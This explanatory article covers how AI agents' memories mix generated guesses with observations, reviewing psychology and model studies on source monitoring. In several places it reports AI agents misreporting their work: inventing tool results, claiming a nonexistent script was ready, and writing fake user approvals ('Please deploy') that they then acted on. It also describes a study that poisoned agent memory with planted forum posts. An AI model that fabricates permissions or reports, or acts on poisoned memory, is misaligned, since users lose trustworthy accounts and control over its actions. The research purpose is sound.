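# Keeping imagined and observed experience separate in AI agents' memory

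## What an agent observes, what it generates, and how the two get mixed

An AI agent is a language model or other learned system that acts in steps. It requests an action, such as reading a file or running a command, receives the result, and uses it to choose the next action. Many agents also keep a memory, a store of text that lasts beyond a single step and often beyond a single conversation. Part of that store is episodic memory, which holds records of particular events in the agent's history that it can retrieve later. For example, a coding assistant may look up how it handled a similar bug last month.

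The store usually holds two kinds of material. Some came from outside the agent, such as the output of a command or a message from the user. The model generated the rest, such as guesses, plans, summaries, and predictions of what an action would do. Both are stored as ordinary sentences, so if the software does not keep track of where each one came from, the agent can later mistake its own guess for evidence. Storing or using generated content as if the agent had observed it is called contamination.

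### The memory loop

*Context Compaction Theory* (2026) describes an agent as an application that repeatedly calls a language model and executes the actions the model requests. Between calls, the application holds a state, which includes the user's messages, the model's responses and the results of actions. The model has access to that state only through its input, which the application has to build for every call. While the state is small, the application sends all of it. But the input has a maximum size, the context window, and the state exceeds it during a long task. Many applications then use compaction, in which a model writes a summary and the application replaces the older history with it. The model no longer receives anything the summary omits.

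With long-term memory, the same loop runs over days or months. The agent acts, gets a result and writes a note. Later, a search of the store finds the note, the application pastes it into the model's input, and the model picks another action. The result of that action goes into another note. On every pass, the model reads some text that it wrote earlier.

Little distinguishes this text from the rest of the input. Chat applications mark each contribution with special tokens that name a role, such as system, user or assistant. In the discussion under Young's post *Claude Code sometimes hallucinates user messages*, one participant pointed out that without these markers the model would receive a single run of text, with nothing to show that it was a conversation. The roles are also broad. *Claude user role is not human* (2026), an analysis of one person's logs from Anthropic's coding agent Claude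 Code, found that 86.7% of the entries with the role "user" did not plausibly come from a human. These entries were tool results, which Anthropic's interface treats as user messages, and text that Claude Code had inserted. The sources of a retrieved note are even harder to tell apart, because the note arrives as one block even if it combines tool output with guesses.

### Observed and generated, true and false

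An observed record is a record of something that reached the agent from outside. A generated record is one whose content the agent or another model produced. The distinction concerns origin only, and it leaves open whether the content is true. Take an agent that has to find out why a nightly backup failed. All four combinations can turn up in one investigation:

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Observed** | The backup log shows a write error at 02:00, and the write did fail. | The user writes that nobody has touched the backup settings, but a colleague changed them on Monday. |
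| **Generated** | The agent predicts that the next backup will fail as well, and it does. | The agent notes that it has checked the free space on the disk, but it never ran the command. |

Origin still matters, because an observation tells the agent something new about the world, even if the user or the sensor turns out to be wrong. Even a good guess contains only what the agent already had. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) concludes that an agent acting on a memory must weigh its provenance, the stored history of where and when a record originated and which earlier records it came from. A first-hand observation should be treated differently from a claim by an agent that nobody has reason to trust.

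Suppose the agent investigating the backup reads the log and finds the write error, which is the only thing it observes about the failure. It notes that the disk might be full, a sensible guess, though a lost network connection, a wrong permission or a failing drive would also produce a write error. It then reasons that it could delete old logs to free some space, and that the next backup would go through. The session ends before the agent has checked the disk or deleted anything. A model condenses the notes into one line for long-term storage: "the disk was full and deleting logs fixed it".

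The agent observed neither the cause nor the remedy in this line. When saving it, the agent dropped the "might" from its guess and changed an imagined action from the conditional to the past tense. When another backup fails a month later, a search for similar problems returns this line. The agent then deletes the logs, possibly including the ones that would have shown the real cause.

### Source monitoring in people

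People also confuse what they imagined with what they perceived. In *Reality Monitoring*, Johnson and Raye (1981) proposed that memories of perceived events contain, on average, more sensory detail and more information about time and place, while memories of imagined events contain more traces of the mental work that produced them. People use these differences to tell the two apart, so they can mistake an unusually vivid fantasy for something that happened.

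Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay (1993), in *Source Monitoring*, extended the account to every judgement about where a remembered item came from, such as which of two friends made a rude remark. Reality monitoring is the part that distinguishes what was perceived from what was imagined. In their account, people infer a memory's source from its features rather than reading it off a label. They usually do this quickly and without noticing, and occasionally by slow, deliberate reasoning.

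Imagination inflation is a well-known error of this kind. Garry, Manning, Loftus and Sherman (1996) asked people to imagine childhood events that they had rated as unlikely to have happened to them, such as breaking a window with a hand. Their confidence that these events had happened rose more than it did for events they had not imagined. Pezdek and Eddy (2001) objected that very low ratings drift upwards on a second test anyway. Garry and colleagues replied that such drift should affect imagined and unimagined events alike, so it could not explain the gap between them. Goff and Roediger (1998) could verify what participants had done, because they had them perform some small actions in the laboratory, such as breaking a toothpick, and imagine others. Participants were later more likely to say they had performed an action if they had imagined it. Other experiments found a similar effect when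 people merely explained how an event could have happened or paraphrased a description of it, which an agent that writes notes does all the time.

Language models also seem to infer authorship from features of the text. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) found that when a text's style conflicts with its role marker, the model's internal representation of who wrote the text follows the style. Unlike human memory, software can attach a label to a record and keep it there, although whether a model uses the label is an empirical question.

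### Invented results and invented messages

Contamination can begin before anything is summarised, when an action fails or returns nothing and the model writes the result it expected. *Your Agent Lied About Running the Code*, by Wu Long, describes a report of this in OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal agents. A user asked for a script that would read a data file and print basic statistics. The command failed because the computer could not find Python. The agent still reported column names and row counts, and told the user that the script was ready in the workspace, where no such file existed. The error message was in the model's input when it wrote this. A memory that kept only the agent's final report would contain the invented results without the error that contradicts them.

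Claude Code users have also reported that the model sometimes invents plausible output for cancelled commands. When the agent runs several commands at once and one fails, the software cancels the others and their results come back empty. *Why does Claude Code's Opus 4.8 fabricate tool results?* (2026) collects these reports, including one about an invented user instruction. The page's maintainer sells a handbook on the problem, and the reports don't show how often it occurs.

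An invented instruction can do more damage than an invented result, since agents treat the user's words as permission. *The worst bug I’ve seen so far in Claude Code* (Dwyer, 2026) describes the best-known case. The programmer Gareth Dwyer asked Claude Code to list the five worst errors in a draft article. It found five bad typos, then wrote "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy." and published the draft. When Dwyer questioned this, it insisted that Dwyer had written the message. On another occasion, it asked whether to re-run an incomplete flight search, then replied in the user's voice that the existing results were enough and that the user would check the missing routes by hand. Dwyer could easily undo the damage both times.

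People disagree about whether the model or the surrounding software was at fault. In a follow-up, *Claude mixes up who said what* (2026), Dwyer's theory was that the harness, the software that runs the model, was labelling the model's internal reasoning as messages from the user. An update to the article records doubts about this theory, because readers had seen similar behaviour in other interfaces and with other models, including on ChatGPT's website. The behaviour also seemed to occur when a conversation approached the limit of the context window.

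Other reports complicate the theory of a harness bug. Young and a colleague had Claude Code monitoring training runs in a loop when it began to write itself messages that opened with "Human:". Some contained instructions to change how it monitored the runs, which it followed. They saw this with both Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Another participant in that discussion interrupted Claude Code after it had approved its own proposal to commit some changes. This time it agreed that the user had not written the approval and disregarded it, so the agent does not always persist in the false attribution when challenged. In May 2026, a user of Cursor, another company's coding tool, reported in *Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript* that Claude Opus 4.7 had offered a list of options, a message choosing option B had appeared, and the agent had carried on as though the user had sent it.

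The Cursor report makes it less likely that a fault specific to Claude Code's software is the whole explanation. A model trained to predict all kinds of text can also write the user's side of a conversation, though role markers normally prevent this. Still, the two harnesses could both have bugs. Anthropic does not appear to have commented publicly on Dwyer's case, and what it has published on related problems is consistent with either explanation. In a post-mortem on Claude Code, Anthropic traced forgetfulness and odd tool choices to a software bug that kept dropping the model's earlier reasoning from later requests. But in its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, it reported that the model was less likely than previous models to "hallucinate inputs", treating the invention of inputs as a trait that varies between models. Either way, a transcript in memory with "please deploy" under the user's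 name gives every later session a record of permission that the user never gave.

### Plans that harden into facts

Storing a plan is harmless as long as the record shows that it is a plan. Compaction makes this difficult because summary instructions usually call for plans and events together. Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, collected 29 such instructions from widely used agent systems, and 21 of them called for decisions or next steps. They then ran GPT-5.6 Luna three times on each of 90 tasks in AppWorld, a set of simulated phone and office applications, using OpenClaw's compaction instructions. A judge model compared every entry in the resulting 667 summaries with the tool outputs and the previous summary.

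Only 3.4% of entries that recorded exact identifiers had no source in either place, compared with 67.7% of open to-dos. These percentages indicate how much of a summary the model generated, not how much of it is wrong. A to-do is a plan, so it will seldom have a source in a tool output. The user's original instructions did not count as a source either. Min and Chen call their figures upper bounds because the judge tends to mark entries as unsupported.

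In 29 of the 35 failed runs that Min and Chen could analyse, the agent failed by carrying out a specific entry in a summary. No tool output supported 22 of those entries, and 3 entries contradicted a tool output. In one task, the user wanted to answer a friend with movie titles "as per their request". In the summary, this became a to-do to send the movie list, and the agent sent every title it had found, including those the friend had not asked for. Failed runs alone don't show how dangerous such entries are, because successful runs may also contain many of them. But when Min and Chen automatically removed the unsupported entries, the share of tasks that the agent solved in all three runs rose by 2.1% to 8.9%, depending on the model and the benchmark, so at least some of the entries were harmful.

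Goals can go wrong in the same way, and for much longer. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on that model family, describes how Gemini 2.5 Pro played an early Pokémon game. In the game's remakes, the player must give a thirsty guard an item called TEA to get past him. The original version, which Gemini was playing, has no such item. Gemini still concluded at several points that it needed the TEA, and it spent "many, many hours" trying to find it or give it to the guard. The idea probably came from text about the remakes in the model's training data.

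Google attributes fixations like this one to goal-setting and to a second instance of Gemini that guided the player. In a worse form, which Google calls "context poisoning", false information about the game state spreads through the goals and the summary and can take very long to undo. The model then pursues impossible goals and may adopt strategies such as letting all its Pokémon faint. The memory loop makes it easy to see why these mistakes persist. A goal is part of the input at every step, so the model meets the mistaken assumption each time it decides what to do, and a failed search for the item looks like a reason to search elsewhere.

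### Summaries that drop "might"

In the backup example, losing a single word turned a guess into a finding. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) tested for this kind of rewriting in two commercial products, mem0 and LangMem, which extract "facts" from conversations and store them. A passing remark that a user had mentioned Alice's promotion was stored as the fact that Alice has administrator's clearance. Both products turned the remark into a confident fact in every constructed case, while a store that kept each message word for word never did.

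To test how the rewriting affects an agent's decisions, Kwon gave the claim in various wordings to an agent that handles access requests. Alice's true clearance was only viewer. When the wording was flat ("Alice's clearance is admin"), all five models granted access beyond what Alice was entitled to. When it read "Alice is probably an admin", two Claude models granted none of the requests, Llama granted 24%, and GPT-4o mini and Qwen granted 40%. Adding a false reference to an official "system of record" to the flat claim made no difference. Most models treated a claim hedged with "reportedly" as a plain assertion. The scenarios are few and hand-made, so the rates don't generalize far, but they suggest that the word "probably" was what had held the agents back. Kwon tested a remark from a user, not the agent, but a product that strips "probably" from a user's sentence could just as easily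 strip "might" from the agent's own "the disk might be full".

This happens because designers want short memory records that take little storage and are quick to find, and hedges, attributions and dates seem to contribute least to an answer, as Kwon (2026) argues in *Explicit, Not Longer*.

Summaries can add false information as well as delete details. *Slipstream* (2026) documents a search in which the agent had already confirmed the name "Tom Thumb". The summary replaced it with an invented name, and the agent pursued a wrong lead from then on. *Compaction as Epistemic Failure* (2026) describes a subtler case in Claude Code. The system killed some commands that ran out of time before finishing. The summaries recorded their partial output as confirmed results, and later sessions, some with newer models, accepted these without checking. The agent had observed that output, but the summarising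 model added the claim that the commands had finished. This error is hard to spot because every figure in the record is authentic.

The same hazards apply to consolidation, in which a system rewrites many records into fewer summaries, rules or facts. *HaluMem* (2025), a benchmark that examines the extraction, updating and use of memories separately, found persistent weaknesses across several memory systems. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) found that consolidation can do harm even when the original material is correct. Its experiments gave agents problems with correct solutions, and after repeated consolidation some agents did worse than with no memory.

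### Simulated outcomes and notes from other agents

Some agents try out an action in a model of the environment before they take it in reality. This yields simulated experience: states, actions and outcomes that come from the model instead of the environment. Simulated experience is useful, but it is unusually easy to confuse with real experience because it has the same parts. A record that reads "deleted logs older than 30 days; 40 GB free; backup completed" could come from a server or from a prediction about one. A guess tends to contain a word like "might" that can be preserved in the record, but a simulated outcome often has no such word. It also has the kind of concrete detail that makes people mistake what they imagined for what they did.

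A note from another agent combines an observation with generated content. Suppose a second agent leaves a message in a shared folder saying that the backup disk is full. When the first agent reads the message, it observes that the second agent wrote it. The content still came from a model, and it is a guess if the second agent never checked the disk. Recording only "disk full" would make that guess look like an observation, so an accurate record would also include who wrote the note and what evidence that agent had.

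Authority can spread this way as well as belief. According to claudekit, a site that tracks changes to Claude Code, messages that one session relays to another stopped carrying the user's authority in version 2.1.166, and the receiving session now refuses relayed permission requests.

### Background tasks that share the user's session

Personal agents increasingly work while nobody is talking to them. OpenClaw's heartbeat mechanism, for example, wakes the agent at intervals to check email, message channels or news feeds. These background turns do not appear in the chat window, but by default they run in the same session as the user's conversation, so whatever the agent reads during them sits in the same context as what the user has told it. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT!* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) tested how this affects the agent's later answers.

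The researchers built a closed copy of Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, and planted misleading posts on it, covering nine scenarios. The posts recommended software versions with known security holes, praised fictional financial services with a hidden flaw, or cited papers that do not exist. Five OpenClaw agents read them during heartbeat turns. The agents all ran on Claude Haiku 4.5 and differed only in the personality their instructions prescribed. Each agent's user then asked it a related question, and a model judged whether the answer followed the misleading post.

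In the first study, the agents read the post and answered the question in the same session. When a moderator had written the post and all the comments approved of it, the agent with the "Bold" personality gave a misled answer in 61.1% of runs and the "Skeptical" one in 16.7%. The approving comments had more effect than the moderator's rank. Access to web search did not reliably help, partly because the agents could choose not to use it.

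In the second study, Zhang and colleagues filled the rest of the session with ordinary tasks, had the user ask the agent to save what it had learned, and then asked the question in a new session. The third study repeated this under more natural conditions. The misleading post was one of twenty, the feed kept growing, and OpenClaw trimmed old material from the context as it normally does. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent saved the false content and the share in which it later gave a misled answer without web search.

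| User's request to save | Single post: saved | Single post: misled | One post in twenty: saved | One post in twenty: misled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Casual hint | 26.7% | 17.8% | 8.9% | 4.4% |
| Polite request | 40.0% | 24.4% | 17.8% | 11.1% |
| Direct instruction | 64.4% | 42.2% | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| Request to review the whole session | 91.1% | 75.6% | 28.9% | 17.8% |

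With web search, the highest rate of misled answers fell from 75.6% to 42.2% in the second study and from 17.8% to 11.1% in the third. Each figure comes from 45 runs (five agents in nine scenarios), so the drop from 17.8% to 13.3% in the fourth column is a difference of two runs. The first row shows that the agents saved none of the false content without a request from the user. Lasting contamination occurred only when a user who did not know what the session contained asked for something ordinary.

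The agents observed the false posts and invented nothing, but the provenance of the claims was lost. A stranger's claim on a forum came back in a later session as part of what the agent knew, and the user had never had the chance to see its source. Zhang and colleagues compare this with failures of source monitoring in people. A guess the agent made during a background turn would enter the shared session by the same path, although they did not test that.

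Their figures come from one small model and the January 24, 2026 version of OpenClaw. A fix proposed that February would remove heartbeat turns from the transcript when the agent had found nothing to report. Background turns would still share the user's session, and what the agent reads in them could still enter the context it answers from.

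## Testing whether a model can tell its own words from what it was given

Records would not need labels if the model could tell which ones it had imagined and which it had observed. The agent in the backup example would read "the disk was full and deleting logs fixed it", recognise its own speculation, and check the disk before deleting any logs. Researchers have tested this ability by asking models where a word or a text came from, and by altering a model's internal activity to see what it reports.

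### The word-pair experiments

*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) adapts a word-pair method that psychologists use to study reality monitoring in people. In half of the trials, the model receives both words of a pair and copies the second. In the other half, it receives only the first word and comes up with a second. In both cases, it also rates how closely the two words are related. It then judges whether the second word was external (supplied) or internal (its own), and rates its confidence from 1 to 6. Because the model writes the second word in every trial, the word's presence in its reply doesn't show where the word came from. The model has to work out whether the word was already in the message it was answering.

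The researchers tested six open models. Four were versions of Google's Gemma 3, with 12 or 27 billion parameters, each size with and without extra training that prepares a model to run at lower numerical precision. The other two were Meta's Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, and Llama 4, which is larger but uses only part of its network for each word.

They also varied how much the model had to remember. In the single-turn setup, it did everything in one reply. In the trial chain, it did the same tasks one at a time over four turns. In the episodic chain, it worked through 10 or 20 pairs before the first question about sources, so the answer could be many turns back.

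All six models correctly attributed every one of their own words in both the single-turn arrangement and the trial chain. This is limited evidence that they can tell the difference, because the word and the request that produced it were still in the same exchange, and most models leaned towards answering "internal", which is the correct answer for their own words. Results for supplied words varied. Llama 3.3 was right 94.4% of the time in a single turn and 100% in the trial chain, but the smallest Gemma was right only 47.9% of the time in the trial chain.

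Many of these errors began before the model was asked about the source, when it failed to copy the supplied word and wrote a different one. This made the right answer to the source question unclear. These copying errors were the strongest predictor of a wrong attribution, but not the only cause. Even when the smallest Gemma copied the word correctly in the trial chain, it named the right source only 53.5% of the time.

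### After a delay

The episodic chain reversed the pattern. Without feedback, the models correctly attributed 76.3% of the supplied words but only 38.5% of their own, calling the other 61.5% "external". A model that had forgotten where the words came from and guessed evenly would have scored about 50% on each kind. The much lower score on their own words reflects a bias towards answering "external", which also raised their score on the supplied words. In the most extreme case, one of the larger Gemma models called all of its own words external in 376 of 400 conversations.

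People show a similar bias with these word pairs. In an agent's memory, this error is more dangerous than the reverse, because the agent then treats its own guess as something it was told.

Ranjan and colleagues separated bias from the ability to tell the two kinds of words apart by using a standard measure from signal detection theory, d′ = z(H) − z(F). H is the share of its own words that the model calls internal, F is the share of supplied words that it calls internal, and z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. A d′ of 0 means the model calls both kinds internal equally often and so cannot tell them apart. Without feedback, most of the models were close to 0. Llama 3.3 was the exception, scoring 2.0 after 10 pairs and 1.6 after 20. If a model had no bias and a d′ of 2.0, about 84% of its answers would be correct, so at least one of the six models could do the task fairly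 well.

In half of the conversations, each new message included feedback on whether the model's previous answer was right. With feedback, accuracy was 56.5% for supplied words and 56.7% for the models' own, so the gap between them disappeared. Overall accuracy was 57.4% without feedback and 56.6% with it. On average, feedback removed the bias but did not improve discrimination, though individual models moved in opposite directions. Llama 3.3 rose to a d′ of 2.3 after 10 pairs, while the smallest Gemma fell to about −1, which means that it labeled supplied words as its own more often than it did the words it had produced. Feedback also more than tripled the odds of a copying error.

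In these experiments, a model's confidence was not a reliable guide to which of its attributions a designer should accept. Confidence was higher for right answers in the single-turn and trial-chain experiment. After a delay, however, average confidence in right and wrong answers differed by a thousandth of a point on the six-point scale, and confidence depended mainly on which model was answering. Llama 3.3's confidence became less informative as its answers became more accurate. With feedback and 10 pairs, a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one only about a third of the time. This was partly because the model was more confident about one kind of word than the other. Among supplied words alone, its confidence tracked accuracy better than before.

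Ranjan and colleagues tested single words, which differ greatly from an agent's notes, and did not test retrieved documents, tool outputs or any frontier model. They also used their software's default context length, which could have affected the results if the longer conversations exceeded it. Still, the experiments show that a good score within one exchange is poor evidence of how a model will do later in a conversation.

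### Recognising longer texts

In *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) tested whether up to 21 models could tell their own summaries, chat replies, safety answers and code from those of other models. Earlier studies had disagreed on whether models can do this, and the new results suggest that the disagreement came largely from how each study posed the question. Models did better when they compared two texts than when they judged one, and better when the text appeared in a user's message than when it appeared as their own earlier turn. When they judged a single text presented as their own earlier turn, they were close to chance at telling their writing from that of equally capable models.

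The models' apparent recognition of their own text was partly a judgement of quality. They tended to claim whichever text they considered better, so they were nearly perfect when the other text came from a much weaker model and worse than chance when it came from a stronger one. Asking which text was better gave results that correlated closely with those from asking which one the model had written. Most models still beat chance when the other text came from an equally capable model, so quality explains only part of the result. But a model that relies on quality will be most likely to deny writing its clumsiest guesses, which are the ones it most needs to recognise.

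Style matters too, and *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* found that it matters more than role labels. *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models* (Hua, Yun and Pavlick, 2026) reports something similar for 11 models that accept images and text. The models used both structural markers and content to work out which input a piece of information came from, and content tended to outweigh the markers when the kinds of input were very different.

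This is a problem for summarised memories. A model that relies on style could often tell a raw error message from a model's speculation, because the two are written so differently. That difference disappears once a model has rewritten both as smooth sentences in one note.

St. Amand and colleagues fine-tuned three models on a small number of examples to recognize their own writing, and the models generally improved even on kinds of question that the training had not included. As a side effect, two of the three generally ranked their own answers to a standard set of instructions higher than before. When the researchers trained a model to identify another model's writing as its own, its preference shifted to that model's answers.

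*Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) describes a related problem, in which models rate the same action more favourably when it appears to be their own earlier output. An agent may therefore trust a guess more after recognising it as its own, even though that recognition is meant to make it more cautious.

### Results on frontier models

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested some of the strongest models of late 2025 and early 2026. They asked everyday questions such as "Tea or coffee?" and kept the questions that a model answered the same way in seven phrasings. They then inserted text into the model's side of the conversation, such as an argument for the option it had not chosen. Finally, they asked the model whether all of that text was its own.

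Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9% to 35% of the insertions that contradicted its preference, depending on where they were, and never flagged untouched text. Averaging its accuracy on inserted and untouched text gives 55% to 68%, compared with 50% for guessing. The wording of the question made a large difference. Under the most favourable instructions, the model detected 95% of insertions into its reasoning, although warning models in advance also produced more false alarms.

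In longer transcripts, Claude Opus 4.5 was good at telling its own coding sessions from those of other models but close to chance on chat logs, while GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern. Some models were more likely to say they had written a coding session if it had succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 denied writing nearly all of the sessions, including most of its own successful ones. But it ranked first among 14 models in a more controlled test, in which the researchers replaced single turns in otherwise identical conversations. One apparent success was partly due to hidden tags that the testing software had accidentally left in GPT-5.2's messages. Claude Opus 4.5 cited these tags as evidence of authorship.

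All these figures come from asking the model directly. When the researchers only told models to continue a conversation with a replaced turn, the models almost never remarked on the replacement, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever did. An agent at work is in the same position, since nobody asks it at each step whether it wrote or observed what it is reading. Even a direct question may not help. Claude Code insisted to Dwyer that its own instruction had come from the user, although the conversation was still available to it. Newer models may do better, but these studies did not include them.

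### Whether a model knows what it meant to write

Style and quality are clues in the text, but a model might also have better evidence from internal traces of what it was about to write. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, looked for such traces using concept injection. To find the pattern for "bread", for example, the experimenter records the model's internal activity in response to "Tell me about bread" and subtracts the average activity for other words. Adding the result to the model's activity during another task activates the concept of bread, even though the word isn't in the input.

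Lindsey showed Claude models a sentence, asked for the first word that came to mind, and replaced the answer with an unrelated word such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that word, Claude Opus 4.1 usually said it was an accident. But if Lindsey injected the activity pattern representing "bread" while the model was processing the sentence, before the forced answer, the model more often accepted the word as intended and made up a reason for it. Injecting a different word's pattern, or injecting the "bread" pattern after the answer, did not have this effect. The model's judgment therefore depended partly on its earlier internal activity, and altering that activity could make it claim a word it had not chosen.

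Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable". When asked directly about injected thoughts in a separate experiment, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named about 20% of them, with no false alarms in 100 control trials.

A model can also respond differently to its own text without being able to report it. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) had five models read their own and each other's replies. Every model predicted the next words with more certainty when the reply was its own. A version of Llama that had not been trained to act as an assistant showed no such difference. But when the researchers asked a Llama model whether someone had inserted the start of its reply, it used a different mechanism, comparing the topic of the reply with the topic it had settled on while reading the question. Swapping the stored topic changed the answer, and the internal signals linked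 to certainty played no part.

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found another gap between a model's internal activity and its output. The output of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model denied that anyone had injected a concept, although its internal activity contained clear signs of detection. When the researchers gave the model a document arguing that AI systems can introspect, its detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

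These results offer little help with long-term memory, because the traces exist only while the model processes one conversation. A note retrieved a month later contains only the words. Asvin G. and Lindsey also did not test how well a model recognizes its own text within a single session when that text alternates with tool outputs and retrieved documents, as it does in an agent.

### Imagined objects reported as seen

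In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) used concept injection to test whether a model confuses an internally activated concept with something it was shown. They gave six vision-language models a plain grey image and injected a concept such as "dog" while each model wrote its answer. Each model had to state what it saw, whether it detected an injected thought, and what the thought was.

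At each position, the injection adds α‖h‖v to the model's internal activity h, where v is the concept's pattern scaled to length 1 and α sets the strength. With α = 0.2, the added part is a fifth as large as h.

In 35% of trials, Gemma-3-27B detected the injection and named the concept without claiming to see it. When the researchers instead asked for the first word that came to mind, it named the concept in 3% of trials, so the injection did more than make the word more likely to come up. The model falsely reported an injection in three of the 972 trials without one. Four of the other five models named the concept no more often than they did in the first-word test, and the fifth did not follow that test's instructions.

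Even Gemma often got the source wrong. At the same strength, it reported seeing the injected object in the blank image in 23% of trials. The share was 0% at half that strength and 51% at double, so Gemma was more likely to mistake a concept for a real object when the concept was more strongly activated. When the researchers deleted a sentence from the instructions explaining that an injected thought is separate from the image, the 23% rose to 65%. When the image showed some other object, the share of fully correct reports fell from 35% to 3%. When the researchers injected a concept into the part of the model's activity that represents the image, Gemma reported seeing the object in almost half of the trials and hardly ever reported an injection.

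The opposite error also occurred. With one rewording of the instructions, Gemma reported an injected thought for 93% of the pictures when nothing had been injected. For a picture of a dog, it reported the thought "loyalty".

The same confusion appeared in an ordinary task. The researchers asked Gemma for one-sentence captions of 108 photographs while injecting an object that was not in them, and up to 87% of the captions mentioned it. The injection had much less effect when they asked Gemma directly whether the object was in the picture, raising the share of wrong "yes" answers from 7% to between 12% and 19%.

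Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues conclude that a model can identify a concept correctly and still be wrong about where it came from, so anyone relying on its reports has to check both the concept and its source. Models can also detect an injection without identifying the injected concept. One of the six models detected 61% of the injections but named only about 3% of the concepts. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes evidence that text-only models often make up the content of an anomaly they have detected. Concept injection is artificial, and it is not yet known whether ordinary hallucinations arise in the same way.

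### What a designer can rely on

Designers should not rely on the model alone to identify where a record came from. The application that executes the agent's commands can store the origin of each result as it arrives. In the episodic word-pair test, a short program could have identified every source by searching the original messages for each word.

Software has more trouble separating an observation from a guess when a model has mixed them in one sentence. The model's judgement may be useful here, especially while the original exchange is still in its input. Asking a specific question, such as "Which command showed that the disk was full?", is safer than asking generally what the model remembers, because someone can check the answer against the log, and they should do so even when the model says it is confident.

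A model's denial that it wrote something can still serve as a warning. A denial from Claude Opus 4.5 would be worth investigating, because that model raised no false alarms in the preference test. Claude Opus 4.6 denied so much of its own coding work that its denials would mean little. Designers therefore have to measure false alarms for the model, instructions and kind of record they use, and measure again when they change the model. The absence of a denial is weaker evidence than a denial, since even Claude Opus 4.5 missed most of the insertions in the standard test.

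## Updating beliefs without counting one's own output as evidence

An agent can learn something new from an observation but not from its own guess, which contains only information the agent already had. Probability theory quantifies this difference.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Suppose that the agent investigating the backup has read the write error and gives a probability of 0.2 to the disk being full. The odds are then 0.2 to 0.8, or 1 to 4. Bayes' rule gives the new odds after a further piece of evidence:

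new odds = old odds × P(evidence if the disk is full) / P(evidence if it is not full)

The fraction is called the likelihood ratio. Suppose the agent finds that another program also failed to write to the disk that night, and such a failure is four times as likely when the disk is full as when it isn't. The odds that the disk is full then rise from 1:4 to 1:1, a probability of 0.5. Evidence that is equally likely whether or not the disk is full has a ratio of 1 and doesn't change the belief.

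Now suppose the agent finds only its own old guess, stored as "the disk was full", and treats it as an observation that is four times as likely if the disk is full as if it isn't. Its belief rises to 0.5. In the next session it retrieves the same line and multiplies the odds by four again, giving odds of 4 to 1, or a probability of 0.8. After a third reading the odds are 16 to 1 and the probability is about 0.94, high enough for the agent to consider deleting the logs sensible.

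The agent has learned nothing about the disk in the meantime. It wrote the guess because of the write error, which it had already taken into account, and it would have written the same guess if the real cause had been a failing drive, so the correct ratio is 1 at every reading. Even if the line had recorded a real observation, only the first reading should have counted, and the belief should have stopped at 0.5. The error can grow further if the agent also writes its raised confidence into new notes.

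### The prize-or-frog problem

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) traces this mistake to the way sequence models learn. These models, which include language models, learn to predict recorded behaviour, and people then use the predictions to choose actions. In the paper's simplest example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog, with both arrangements equally likely. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from records of many such games, but the records show only which box the expert opened and what was in it.

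The model predicts the expert very well. Before the expert moves, the model gives each box a probability of one half. Once the expert opens box 1, the model correctly predicts a prize with certainty.

Then the model has to play by itself. It imitates the expert by picking a box according to its own predictions, which amounts to tossing a coin. Say it picks box 1. If it treats this choice like one of the expert's choices in the records, it is conditioning on the choice, and Bayes' rule gives:

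P(prize in box 1 | box 1 chosen) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1

The 1 and the 0 are the probabilities that the expert would open box 1 if the prize were in box 1 and in box 2, respectively. The model now assigns probability 1 to the prize being in the box it picked, and it would have done the same after picking box 2, but half the time the box it picks will contain the frog.

The calculation goes wrong because it uses the expert's probabilities for a choice the expert didn't make. The model would have picked box 1 half the time wherever the prize was, so the calculation should be:

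P(prize in box 1 | do(box 1 chosen)) = (½ × ½) / (½ × ½ + ½ × ½) = ½

The "do" is the do-operator from the theory of causation. It marks a value that someone set rather than one that arose in the usual way, and Ortega and colleagues call such a choice an intervention. In the recorded games, the location of the prize, which was hidden from the model, affected both the expert's choice and what the expert found. This common cause is why the expert's choice was such a good sign of a prize. The location has no effect on the model's coin toss, so the do-operator removes the link from the location to the choice and keeps every other link.

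One of the links it keeps runs from the choice to its result. With L for the location, the two ways of updating after the model has opened a box are:

conditioning: P(L | choice, result) ∝ P(L) × P(choice | L) × P(result | L, choice)

intervention: P(L | do(choice), result) ∝ P(L) × P(result | L, choice)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The only difference is the factor for the choice. A model that doesn't condition on its choice can open box 1, find the frog, and conclude that the prize is in box 2. It learns from the effects of its actions but not from the actions themselves. A model that conditioned on its choice can't reach that conclusion, because it had given finding the frog a probability of zero.

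A similar problem arises with incident reports. An engineer who writes "the disk was full" has usually looked at the disk, so in the text that language models learn from, the sentence is good evidence that the disk was full. What the engineer saw on the screen is the hidden common cause. Like the imitator with the boxes, an agent that writes the same sentence after reading only a write error hasn't made that observation, so its sentence adds no evidence beyond the error.

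### Repeated choices

A second example in the paper shows how the error can persist despite real results. Of five slot machines, the best pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The recorded expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Ortega and colleagues let a model that didn't know which machine was best imitate this expert for twenty rounds, in three runs with conditioning and three with intervention.

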